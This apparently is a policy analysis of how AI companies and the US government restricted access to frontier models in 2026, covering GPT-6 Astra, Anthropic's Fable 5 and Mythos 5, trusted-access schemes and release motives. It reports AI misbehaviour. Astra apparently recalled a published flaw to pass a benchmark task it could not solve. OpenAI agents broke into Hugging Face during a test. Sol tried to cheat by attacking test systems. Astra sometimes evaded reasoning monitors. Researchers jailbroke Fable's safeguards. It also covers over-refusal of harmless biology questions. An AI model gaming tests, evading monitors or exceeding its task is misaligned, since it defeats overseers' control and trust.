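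OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertised a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known browser flaws into exploits, but the system card warns that Astra may have seen some of the answers in training. In one case, Astra could not exploit the flaw it was given, so it recalled and used a different published flaw.

### What the public gets, and who gets more

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Some organisations in Daybreak got it first, and paying ChatGPT users and API customers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

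Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the public version of Astra will review code for security problems but blocks the creation of exploits. In OpenAI's tests, this version completed 2.4% of requests for exploits that demonstrate a flaw, about half as many as the public Sol. Astra is much better at hacking than Sol, but ordinary users get less hacking help from it as long as the safeguards hold. OpenAI also trained Astra to be stricter with accounts it considers risky, refusing most of their dual-use hacking questions.

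The first Daybreak organisations had a head start of only days, with the full public safeguards on. OpenAI reserved advanced security work for a small group of testers, with Daybreak Blue to follow. In tests, Blue access raised Astra's completion rate to 92% for demonstration exploits and 76.9% for red teaming, but only to 3.5% for the advanced requests that GPT-5.6-Cyber nearly always completes. So for a time, a Red member could get more help with an attack from GPT-5.6-Cyber, an older and weaker model, than a Blue member could expect from Astra.

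OpenAI has since moved its specialist models to the new generation too. Its *Deployment safety* page now lists a system card for GPT-6 Cyber and updates from late October.

OpenAI warned that these safeguards might slow or stop ordinary users' legitimate tasks, including long ones unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that people using ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review a flagged action and continue, but a task running through the API stops.

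### Why OpenAI released it anyway

Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public in April because it did not think any company's safeguards were good enough. OpenAI made the opposite judgement about Astra in *Path to Astra* (2026). Its Preparedness Framework allows it to release a Critical model if the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI believed Astra's did. It had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen those safeguards. It also wanted AI to benefit as many people as possible, and defenders to find flaws before attackers could.

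Testing produced some evidence that the safeguards worked. In a set of attempted hacking jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests without help from the classifiers, compared with 59% for Sol. Four private firms tested the full system and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one, even though OpenAI let them see which layer had blocked each attempt. But OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits. It says it has dealt with those and expects that others exist.

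OpenAI also had to consider the danger that Astra would attack something on its own initiative. In July, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) had broken into Hugging Face during a hacking test. OpenAI then built a similar test with very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to cheat in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI also runs a monitor that reads Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task when the model seems to be exceeding its instructions.

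That monitor is weaker than it sounds. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra can control its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes succeeded in evading the monitors when OpenAI told it to. OpenAI stresses that these tests were artificial and that Astra breaks safety rules less often than Sol. But OpenAI still released Astra, its most capable model at hacking, while one of the main ways of monitoring it was becoming less reliable.

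OpenAI also made the final decision itself. Its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and the company's leaders approved the release, based on an internal report that the public can read only in summary. OpenAI has good reasons to keep some details from attackers, but it stood to earn money from Astra, and outsiders cannot check how it judged that the remaining risk was low enough.

### GPT-Rosalind and biology

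OpenAI brought the same approach to biology in April 2026 with GPT-Rosalind, a specialist model offered only to vetted users. By November it had published safety information for a successor, GPT-Rosalind-6. It runs a separate scheme, Trusted Access for Biology Research, for its general models.

The biology scheme admits organisations, while Trusted Access for Cyber also takes individuals. For biology, OpenAI checks the institution, reviews what it wants to do and monitors its use of the model. Vetting institutions probably suits biology better than security, where many skilled people work alone. A university or drug company is already responsible for the safety of its laboratories, and OpenAI can take that into account.

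Members can get some help that the public models block, if their work justifies it. For everyone else, OpenAI blocks help with tasks such as fixing a failed experiment with a respiratory virus, improving a method for growing a toxin, and producing more of a restricted substance. A vaccine laboratory might need help with failed virus experiments every week. OpenAI blocks the most dangerous kinds of help for members too.

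OpenAI doesn't expect its safeguards to catch every dangerous answer. It assumes that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need help repeatedly as different steps went wrong, so frequent refusals and bans would slow them down even if a few answers got through. This is plausible for a beginner, but refusals and bans would be less of an obstacle to an expert who needs help with only one difficult step.

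SecureBio tested how well Astra's safeguards separate harmful biology questions from harmless ones. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. It answered 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. A biologist outside the scheme would therefore get no answer to about one harmless question in 21, compared with one in 100 with Sol.

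## Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6: the US government decides who gets access

Until June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves who could use their models. Over the next four weeks, the US government forced Anthropic to block foreigners from using its two newest models, and Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone. OpenAI then launched its new models to about 20 customers, after telling the government who those customers were.

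| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump orders a scheme for reviewing advanced models before release | Companies may choose whether to take part |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic withdraws them | The government compels the ban, and Anthropic extends it to everyone |
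| 26 June | Mythos 5 returns for some US organisations | The government gives permission |
| 26 June | OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers | OpenAI, at the government's request |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts its controls, and Fable 5 returns the next day | The government, then Anthropic |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public | OpenAI, after talks with the government |

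### The June order

The White House had postponed a nearly identical order in late May, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up secret tests of how well AI models can hack. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and codebreaking, uses these tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" to get it early.

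All of this is voluntary. The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence or permit for releasing AI models.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to the trusted partners, though news reports usually described them as a review before public release. A model could therefore go to the government, then to the partners, and then to the public. The order doesn't limit how long the partners' stage lasts, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days.

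Access for trusted partners is meant to give defenders a head start, as in Project Glasswing. The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

Officials had 60 days to design the scheme. Anthropic had no procedure to follow when it released Fable 5 a week after the order.

### Why a ban on foreigners shut out Americans

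On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

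Anthropic switched off both models for all customers that day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the directive took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A payment card or an internet address may suggest where someone lives, but not their citizenship. Blocking every country except the United States would still have given access to a Canadian working in Boston. Nationality is even harder to check for business accounts, because one customer may have thousands of employees and may pass on requests from its own users.

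Meta had an easier task when it kept some Llama 3.2 models out of the European Union, because its licence restricted use by location and left users to work out whether it applied to them. Lutnick's letter made Anthropic responsible for sorting its users by nationality. OpenAI's trusted access programme could perhaps have done this sorting for individuals who had already sent in a passport, but Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people.

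In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality.

### An export licence for typing a question

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Anthropic could have applied for licences to serve foreigners, but it had none on 12 June, so in practice the letter banned it from serving them.

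The letter cited two legal grounds, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown. The first was a 2018 law that lets the department place interim controls on new technologies essential to national security. The second was a rule on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. That risk was the administration's main security argument. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Lutnick's letter warned of it.

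Mayer Brown accepts that the fear had a factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do, but is more doubtful about the legal basis. The government had previously tried to control the export of model weights, but Fable's users never receive the weights. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had advised that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it.

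The breadth of the ban is also hard to justify on the stated grounds, because the rule on military intelligence applies only to particular countries and the letter covered all foreigners, including Canadians. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its powers.

The directive let the government use a developer's control over its hosted model. Lutnick could have such a model switched off within hours, whereas a letter to Meta about Llama 2 would not have affected the copies people already had.

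### What Amazon's researchers found

The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a member of Glasswing. The researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards and made it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Anthropic tested other models on the same material. Its older Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could write the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models. Anthropic argued that if a jailbreak this narrow was grounds for recalling a model, no leading developer could release anything.

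Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, came to a similar view after reading an analysis of Amazon's research. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" thought the government's action had a factual basis, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. Other public models, including Chinese ones, also posed every risk he had found in the analysis.

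Officials could reply that the particular flaws mattered less than someone getting past the safeguards three days after launch, because the same technique might have worked for something worse. That possibility would be a good reason to investigate quickly, but later evidence does not support it well. Anthropic says the Amazon technique unlocked only the kind of probably harmless request that its classifiers block as a margin for error. It also says that testers from the Commerce Department, which had issued the ban, tried both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

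Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which was eager to get its models back. The government at first gave Anthropic only verbal evidence, so the company had to infer which report had prompted the directive.

Some people suspected that the government had political motives for acting against Anthropic. The Pentagon had already labelled the company a national security risk after it raised ethical and safety concerns about the use of AI in war, and Anthropic was suing. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads Trump's council of technology advisers, blamed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for alarming Washington by saying in effect that he had built "a cyber weapon called Mythos". Sacks added that there was some truth in that description. A feud may have made the government quicker to act against Anthropic, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI had to limit its launch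 two weeks later.

To get Fable back, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, although the company considered the technique routine defensive work. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic agreed to this even though it makes Fable somewhat worse for programmers.

Anthropic also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It scores a jailbreak on four things:

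- how far it takes an attacker beyond what other tools already offer
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

Amazon's technique would score very low on the first, if Anthropic's tests are right. In June the government and Anthropic had no agreed way to describe their disagreement, though a shared scale might not have prevented the ban.

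### Two limited launches on one day

On 26 June Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter, which exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic could then restore access to the model for a set of US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, but Fable 5 remained unavailable.

The version with fewer safeguards came back first, perhaps because officials trusted a short list of known users more than they trusted Fable's classifiers to handle everyone else.

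The same day, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 in a limited preview. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the government had asked the company to start with "a small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) goes further, saying that only roughly 20 customers, all approved by the administration, could use the model. TechSpot (2026) cites a report by The Information that officials would approve customers case by case, after two White House offices raised concerns. The administration reportedly hoped that intelligence agencies could identify threats before hostile governments and criminals had the model.

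OpenAI complied because it thought this was the quickest way to a general release, but it said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. In April the company had said it was not appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves, and now officials were helping to make that decision. OpenAI's own rules did not require such a short list, since it had rated Sol, the strongest of the models, below its Critical level for hacking.

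The request was voluntary in that no law or letter is known to have compelled OpenAI to agree. But when Sam Altman spoke to Lutnick about the launch on 24 June, Fable had been offline for 12 days. Altman had good reason to think that refusing might bring OpenAI a letter of its own, so the company probably did not feel free to say no.

Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who had co-written a bill to regulate AI, objected to officials choosing users "company by company". Anthropic, which had a related complaint, says governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

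The Commerce Department lifted its controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after Anthropic withdrew it. Many Glasswing members waited longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over its other domestic and international partners. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce". OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

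### Allies who lost access overnight

The directive applied equally to allies and adversaries. A French hospital and a Chinese spy agency lost access to Fable on the same evening, and neither had a say in when access was restored.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, warns that this will push other countries to seek their own AI. The European Commission had just announced measures on technological independence, and a group of British companies, including the arms maker BAE Systems, said they would design a "fully sovereign" advanced model. Poorer countries may rely more on open-weight models, many of them Chinese. Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen.

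These plans would probably exist without the directive, and RUSI doubts that they will bring real independence. Still, the episode gave their supporters a concrete example. A European company worried about relying on Claude now has to consider what the Commerce Department might do as well as what Anthropic might do, which was its main concern before June.

RUSI does not object to governments inspecting models. The EU's AI Office can also demand access to general-purpose models, but a published law sets out its powers. Under the American order, the threshold for review is classified, so an ally cannot tell which models the government will look at first, or why.

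European leaders met Amodei and the heads of other AI companies at the G7 summit in France in mid-June. According to RUSI, they did not discuss the directive and nothing conclusive came of the meeting.

### Government testers as a separate tier

Government evaluators often get a model before any customer does. In the United States, the evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI shortly before the June order. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that developers sometimes supply versions with reduced safeguards.

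Testers need those versions because refusals can hide what a model is able to do, as they did with gpt-oss, and a tester could mistake a refusal for a lack of ability.

Testing the safeguards, by contrast, requires a model with all of them switched on, as the public will get it. Britain's AISI, the US government and several private firms tested Fable 5 this way before launch. According to Anthropic, testers inside and outside the company spent thousands of hours on this in total. A developer that wants both kinds of test has to give evaluators at least two versions of the model.

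CAISI can also test models after their release, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026). Later testing matters for hosted models because developers keep changing the safeguards, as Anthropic did with Fable's new classifier.

Evaluators in this tier use the model to find out how dangerous it is, whereas security firms in Anthropic's Specialized Access or OpenAI's Daybreak Red use it to test and protect computer systems. The evaluators' findings can affect whether everyone else gets the model.

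The agreements with CAISI are voluntary, as SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* notes. Companies may be more open with testers who have no power to punish them. RUSI says companies are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. CAISI is not a regulator, but it is in the same department as the officials who shut down Fable, so a company might now hesitate to show it an embarrassing result.

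So far Anthropic has instead offered the government more access and help. On the day the controls ended, when it was in a weak position to offer less, it promised government partners expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the evaluators, and computing power for their tests.

### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August but declined to publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials went through the final version with a larger group of companies, but firms that weren't invited did not learn what was in it.

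People briefed on the meetings told Axios that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. During the 30-day review, the government would keep models in high-security environments and log who used them. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, not early versions. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) adds that it was not publicly known which trusted partners would get early access, or whether they could include foreign governments.

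Open-weight models are exempt, which is strange because their release can't be undone. If only one kind of release were reviewed in advance, it should arguably be theirs. The day after the meeting, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials were considering including them.

Even then, the framework would not reach Chinese developers, who have little reason to volunteer. A lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen.

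There is a good case for keeping part of the process secret, because detailed tests of hacking ability could help attackers improve their own systems (Campus Technology, *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). But that does not explain why the confidentiality rules or the criteria for choosing trusted partners must also be secret. Without seeing them, a smaller developer cannot easily tell whether its model is covered or whether a larger rival got better treatment.

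Both opponents and supporters of regulation dislike the arrangement. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that by September a coalition from left and right was asking the White House to publish the text. The White House had still not done so on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

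The administration then turned to what companies do internally. On 29 September six of them signed a one-page voluntary accord with Trump on safety controls and audits, which he described as "self-policing". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes this as a move in the opposite direction from the June order. On 3 December officials and the companies agreed that the companies would have an internal safety team and an external auditor by the end of the year, and minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of the milestones announced that day concerns who gets a new model first.

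## Why companies choose partial release, and who objects

Companies have mostly decided for themselves what to share and with whom, except during four weeks in June and July 2026, when US officials intervened. They have given various reasons for their choices.

| Case | What the company shared | What it held back | From whom | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Smaller versions | The full model, for nearly nine months | Everyone except research partners | Fake news, impersonation and spam |
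| LLaMA, 2023 | The weights, for research | The weights | Anyone Meta had not approved | Misuse |
| AlphaFold 3, 2024 | A website, then weights for academics | Commercial use | Companies | Commercial interests |
| gpt-oss, 2025 | The weights | Some biological knowledge | Everyone | Biological misuse |
| Evo 2, 2025 | Weights, data and code | Knowledge of viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi | Everyone | Biological misuse |
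| Muse Spark, 2026 | Hosted access | The weights, for about six months | Everyone outside Meta | Caution about powerful AI, and later the time needed to set up a new team |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Hosted access | The whole model | Everyone outside about 200 organisations | A head start for defenders, and safeguards that were not ready |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Hosted access | Help with hacking and most biology | The public, though chosen defenders get the hacking help | Misuse |
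| OpenAI's Cyber models, 2026 | Public models that block advanced hacking | Models trained to refuse less | Anyone OpenAI has not vetted | Security work can protect or harm |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Hosted access for about 20 customers | The whole model, for 13 days | Everyone else | The US government's request |

The last column is weak evidence of why companies restrict their models, because a company can have several motives at once and safety sounds better than profit. The restrictions they choose are better evidence, since different motives should lead to different restrictions.

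### Google and Mistral follow

In *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, published the day after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, Carvão (2026) called the project a departure from how companies had released their most advanced closed models. Google took a similar approach on 2 September, when it launched the Fairwind Program, which gives governments, operators of critical infrastructure and large technology platforms early access to its cyber defence models. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, counted more than 650 partners, over three times Glasswing's membership in June. Partners get Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a specialised model, and CodeMender, a program that uses the model to find flaws and to write and check repairs.

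Google then used Fairwind to launch its strongest model, Gemini 4 Argon. It announced Argon on 30 September but at first gave it only to vetted defenders and a few other testers and partners. BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks* quotes Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, who said a safe release at this level "requires a phased approach". On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* reports that consumers needed a paid subscription.

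On 6 October, the French company Mistral offered an early version of Mistral Large 4, a model with about a trillion parameters, through its API. According to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*, Mistral said it would monitor use and automatically block malicious requests, while a private API would let chosen security companies and public authorities test the model's hacking abilities more thoroughly. Mistral published the weights on 29 October. It still reserves a specialised version for selected partners, such as the security company Orange Cyberdefense, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*.

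### Preventing misuse

If a company mainly wants to prevent harm, its restrictions should be strictest where the danger is greatest. It should block a risky ability even for customers who pay well, and take the most care over releases it cannot undo.

Anthropic and OpenAI have done the first of these. Fable sends most biology requests, including harmless ones from paying customers, to a weaker model, and the public version of Astra gives less help with exploits than its weaker predecessor did. Both companies presumably lose some sales this way. A disaster or a government ban would cost them more, so their caution is good business as well as real. DeepMind's restrictions on AlphaFold 3 served profit instead, since they depended on whether users worked for a company.

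Mistral's conduct is harder to interpret. Its monitoring and automatic blocks protected the preview but do not apply to downloaded copies, which have only the refusals Mistral trained into the model. Mistral reports that the model refuses 96.6% of malicious hacking requests, but people who have the weights can train the refusals away. The company admits that the model could make real attacks easier.

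Guillaume Lample, a co-founder of Mistral, defends the release by saying customers have told him they cannot get closed models for defence, or can use them only in very limited ways. With open weights, they own the model and can use it as much as they like. Several Chinese open-weight models score higher on the general index that Mistral cites, so the release may have added little to what attackers could already get. Mistral delayed the weights by three weeks, apparently because it was concerned about misuse, but did not withhold them.

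### A head start for defenders

In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, used the name "differential access" for the argument that defenders should get a head start. The aim is to shape who can use advanced AI hacking tools so that defenders gain more from them than attackers do. Developers should be stricter with more dangerous tools. They can promote low-risk tools to everyone, give riskier ones to users they have checked, and limit the most dangerous to a few defenders. In the strictest case, a government could keep the model, use it to attack other organisations' systems with their permission, and tell them what it found, so most defenders would not need to use the model themselves.

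In 2025, the think tank proposed a project much like Glasswing. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) write in *Beyond Glasswing* that their report that year described a small coalition in which AI developers and "keystone defenders" such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation would use AI to test and repair software. All three organizations became Glasswing launch partners.

Ee and Kraprayoon nonetheless think the companies have carried out only half the strategy. A water utility can do little with free credits if it has nobody to run the model or install the repairs. They want governments to decide which defenders need help first, pay for tools that suit those defenders, and send engineers to work alongside them. National laboratories could supply digital copies of the systems that control power and water, so that developers can test defensive tools without putting the real systems at risk.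 The US health research agency ARPA-H is already investing more than $40 million in tools that find and repair flaws in hospital systems.

A company that wants a head start to work should choose members by how many people they protect, help them repair the flaws they find, and give them enough time. Anthropic chose members this way when it expanded Glasswing, and has since begun to offer engineers as well as models. Google built Fairwind around a repair tool. It has also given $36 million to 35 clinics that provide free security help and have served over 1,250 hospitals, school districts and local utilities.

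Google gave defenders less time. Fairwind's members had Argon for 13 days before the paying public did, while open-source maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found. Still, Google says early testing found a critical flaw that earlier models had missed in software used by hospitals worldwide. Google also trained Argon to refuse to help with attacks, so defenders keep some advantage as long as attackers can't get around the refusals.

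A head start also helps defenders only against attackers who don't already have similar AI capabilities. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that most assessments suggest China already has models with similar hacking abilities or will have them in slightly less than a year. Defenders facing Chinese intelligence services may therefore have no head start.

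### Learning from limited use

A company that restricts a model to learn about it should say what it wants to find out, and let the answers affect what it does next. OpenAI came fairly close to this with GPT-2. Its partners studied questions that mattered to the release decision, and OpenAI published their findings and said that bad news could change the release schedule.

Google said it would use early testers' feedback to strengthen Argon's safeguards before giving more people access, and it did not set a public date. That fits the explanation that companies limit releases to learn from early use. But Google had already said that paying API customers and its top tier of subscribers would be among the next to get access, and they waited only two weeks. A company can fix a safeguard that blocks too much in that time, but it can't learn much about what happens when a hospital relies on the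 model for months.

Mistral announced on the first day of its preview that it would publish the weights on 27 October, and it published them only two days late. It could have postponed the release if the private tests had gone badly. However, Mistral was still training the model during the preview and expected the final version to do better on benchmarks. Its partners were therefore testing a weaker model than the public would get, when a safety test should use one at least as capable.

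Companies may also learn more from a wide release than from a release to a small group. Testers spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards before launch, but Amazon's researchers found a new way past them within three days after it. The outcry from researchers over Fable's hidden safeguard also came after the public release. A quiet trial with chosen partners is therefore weak evidence that a wider release will go well, but it can still be worthwhile because some mistakes would do too much harm if they were discovered in public.

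### Profit and copying

Axios argued in June that selective access gave Anthropic and OpenAI "the best of both worlds", since they could keep dangerous abilities from criminals and still sell them to approved customers. A restricted launch can evidently create demand too, as Axios reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview.

The clearest sign of a commercial motive is a rule that restricts competitors but would not stop a criminal. Llama 2's clause about companies with 700 million users was one such rule, and Mistral Large 4 has another. Anyone may retrain that model and use it commercially, but a company needs a separate licence from Mistral to offer it to others as a service.

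The reasons for Fairwind's rules are more ambiguous. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* page bars members from sharing or reselling access, which protects both Google's sales and everyone else's security. The page also directs applicants to their Google Cloud account team, and organisations without one to the instructions for becoming a customer. Safety doesn't easily explain this requirement, because a power company that runs on Microsoft's cloud is just as important to protect. Google probably excludes free users from Argon for commercial reasons too, although requiring a payment card does make it a little harder to open many anonymous accounts.

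However, profit alone doesn't explain well why Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits to Glasswing and held back a model it could have sold to millions of people.

Protecting against distillation is a narrower commercial motive, but it also matters for security. Ee and Kraprayoon list distillation among the ways a hostile state could acquire hacking abilities, and call it "profoundly difficult to stop". A company could reduce the danger by admitting only a few hundred known organisations, because a rival would have fewer accounts for collecting the model's answers.

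Fear of copying does not seem to be the main reason for restricted launches, because companies have put their best models on public APIs while they still led. Anthropic released a model equal to Mythos Preview after two months. Google put Argon on its public API within two weeks, at an introductory price of $10 per million output tokens, so a rival could collect a billion tokens of answers for $10,000 if Google did not notice. Fear of copying does explain some other measures, such as Fable's distillation classifier and the AlphaFold 3 term against training similar models on its predictions.

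### Computing power

Hosted models need a lot of computing power, so a company might limit access simply because it cannot serve everyone. It would then cap each customer's use or raise the price, and would have little reason to run background checks. AlphaFold Server's daily quota, which applied to every user, fits this pattern.

Scarce computing explains the restricted launches of 2026 less well. Anthropic offered enough credits for Mythos Preview to pay for 800 billion tokens of output, which a company unable to meet demand would be unlikely to do. Google set a low introductory price for Argon and discounted reused input by 95%, which encourages heavy use. Scarce computing may still have affected the timing of these launches, because a small first group makes demand easier to predict. But it cannot explain why a hospital gets a model before an advertising agency does, and none of the companies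 in the table gave it as a reason for choosing some users over others.

### Winning over developers

Companies also have selfish reasons to share their models. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, uses the term "strategic market openness" for the motives of large AI firms that spend billions building models and then publish them. When outsiders build products on a company's free model, they do work the company would otherwise have to do or pay for, and the company gains influence over how other industries use AI.

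Such a company should publish what developers will build on and keep what customers will pay for. OpenAI released gpt-oss but recommended its API to anyone who needed images or built-in tools. Meta publishes some Muse models and keeps its strongest ones on its own servers. Mistral went further by publishing its flagship model, and used the licence to protect its income.

Critics call this "open washing", meaning that a company takes credit for openness while withholding much of what outsiders need to examine or rebuild its model. Foster takes the criticism seriously but argues that even partly open models can cut other firms' costs and help them build skills. A developer in Nairobi who adapts a free model gains the same skills whatever Meta's reasons for publishing it. The motive matters more for predicting what a company will do next, because a company that publishes models to attract developers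 may stop once it has them.

### Keeping governments content

If a company restricts a model to satisfy officials, the restrictions should begin when the officials ask for them and end when the officials agree to lift them. GPT-5.6 is the clearest example of this kind of restriction, because OpenAI rated the model below its own Critical level and said it disliked the arrangement.

Google's reasons for releasing Argon in stages are less clear. Google took part in the US government's voluntary process for early access to powerful models, and its launch order, with trusted partners before the public, matches what the White House had proposed in June. But Google also had its own reasons to start with defenders. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists Fairwind among the model's safety measures. Outsiders can't tell which reason decided the matter, and Google may not have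 had to choose between them.

Governments do not all want the same restrictions. Mistral has an agreement with the French armed forces ministry, and European officials worry about losing access to American models, as they did in June. Pierre Stock, a vice-president at Mistral, says open weights guarantee that nobody can ever cut users off, because copies will exist all over the internet. People worried about misuse object to publishing weights mainly for this reason, but it may be the main attraction for a government that has just watched the US Commerce Department shut down Fable.

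### What outside researchers get

Access programmes can give researchers models and permissions they could not otherwise get. OpenAI's GPT-2 partners studied the largest models months before the public had them. Government testers receive versions with fewer safeguards. Fairwind's terms allow approved organisations to take malicious software apart and simulate attacks for academic research as well as defence.

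Whether hosted access is enough depends on what researchers are studying, as the dispute over LLaMA showed. Hosted access suits studies of a model's answers better than studies of its inner workings. Studying the effect of training data requires even more access, and O'Brien and colleagues had to train their own models to learn what filtering that data does.

Hosted models are also hard to study reliably. The developer can change a model or its safeguards during an experiment, and another team may be unable to repeat the work a year later.

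In 2024 Stephen Casper of MIT and colleagues argued that auditors who can only query a model cannot examine it rigorously. They wanted auditors to be able to inspect and modify it, and to see documents about how the developer built and tested it. A developer can provide this access without handing over the weights by letting researchers work inside its own computer systems, an arrangement the two senators asked Meta about after the LLaMA leak. This takes up the developer's staff time and creates some security risk, and the researchers still depend on an organisation whose product they may criticise.

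That dependence also weakens the evidence for restricted launches. Ee and Kraprayoon support managed access but concede that it makes a developer's claims hard to verify, including Anthropic's claims about Mythos. Most independent experts cannot use the model, yet the public has to decide how worried to be about it.

Researchers who test safeguards behave like attackers. They write dangerous requests, look for ways around refusals and try again when a classifier blocks them. The company may therefore close their accounts or, in principle, sue them for breaking its terms.

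Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour" for such work in 2024. AI companies would promise not to take legal action against people who research safety in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. They would also protect these researchers' accounts from suspension, for instance by letting an independent body such as a university decide who qualifies, or by offering a fair appeal.

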